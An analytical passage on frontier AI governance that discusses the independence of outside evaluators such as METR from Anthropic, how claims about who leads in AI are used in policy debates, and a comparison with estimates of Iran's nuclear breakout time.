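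Choosing the right companies achieves little if the rules for them are weak. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch has considered a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all the leading developers. Critics of the idea fear that the industry would capture the body or that the body would stifle development.

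Supervisors of AI companies also have to be independent of them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators such as METR access like that of an employee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's readiness to criticise Anthropic in public counts against the harshest version of this charge. But the point about authority is strong, because evaluators invited by an AI company lack the agreements between governments under which IAEA inspectors work.

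### How people use claims about AI leads

Claims about who is ahead in AI, or how close someone is to a threshold, already appear in arguments for different policies. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched the performance of American models seven to ten months older. He argued that controls on chip exports to China had become even more important, because they would largely determine whether the United States and its allies kept their lead. Six months later, Ball and Ramakrishnan listed the size of any American lead among the questions they could not settle.

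Companies also cite their rivals as a reason to keep developing AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and he concludes from it that the company will not slow down alone. Such a filing has to warn investors about threats to the business, so it isn't a full account of Anthropic's motives.

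Others draw the opposite conclusion from rapid progress. Cotra reports that the incidents of 2026 and an apparent acceleration in AI progress persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that development should slow down soon. Amodei was among those calling for this. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted his appeal with METR's estimate that his company, Anthropic, was moving twice as fast as the year before.

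The parallel with Iran is well supported insofar as people in both debates use the same evidence to argue for opposite policies. Obama used the one-year breakout estimate to defend the nuclear deal, and Netanyahu used it to attack the deal. People in AI now cite the same rapid progress as a reason to slow down and as a reason not to fall behind. In both cases, their conclusions depend on what they expect their rivals to do, which they can't infer from the breakout estimate or the pace of AI progress.

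There is less evidence that such claims have determined decisions. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the incidents, but they were responding to what models had done rather than to a forecast of what models might soon be able to do. ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of advanced models on unspecified criteria. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether a model's closeness to a dangerous ability played any part, whereas the negotiators of the Iran deal published the breakout time they were aiming for.

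Other parts of the comparison are conjecture. Iran's nearness to a bomb helped bring about a deal in 2015 and an attack ten years later. A government close to a dangerous AI capability might likewise win concessions or provoke a rival to sabotage its data centres, but these cases do not show that either would happen. They also do not show whether outside pressure would make such a government stop or hurry to finish.
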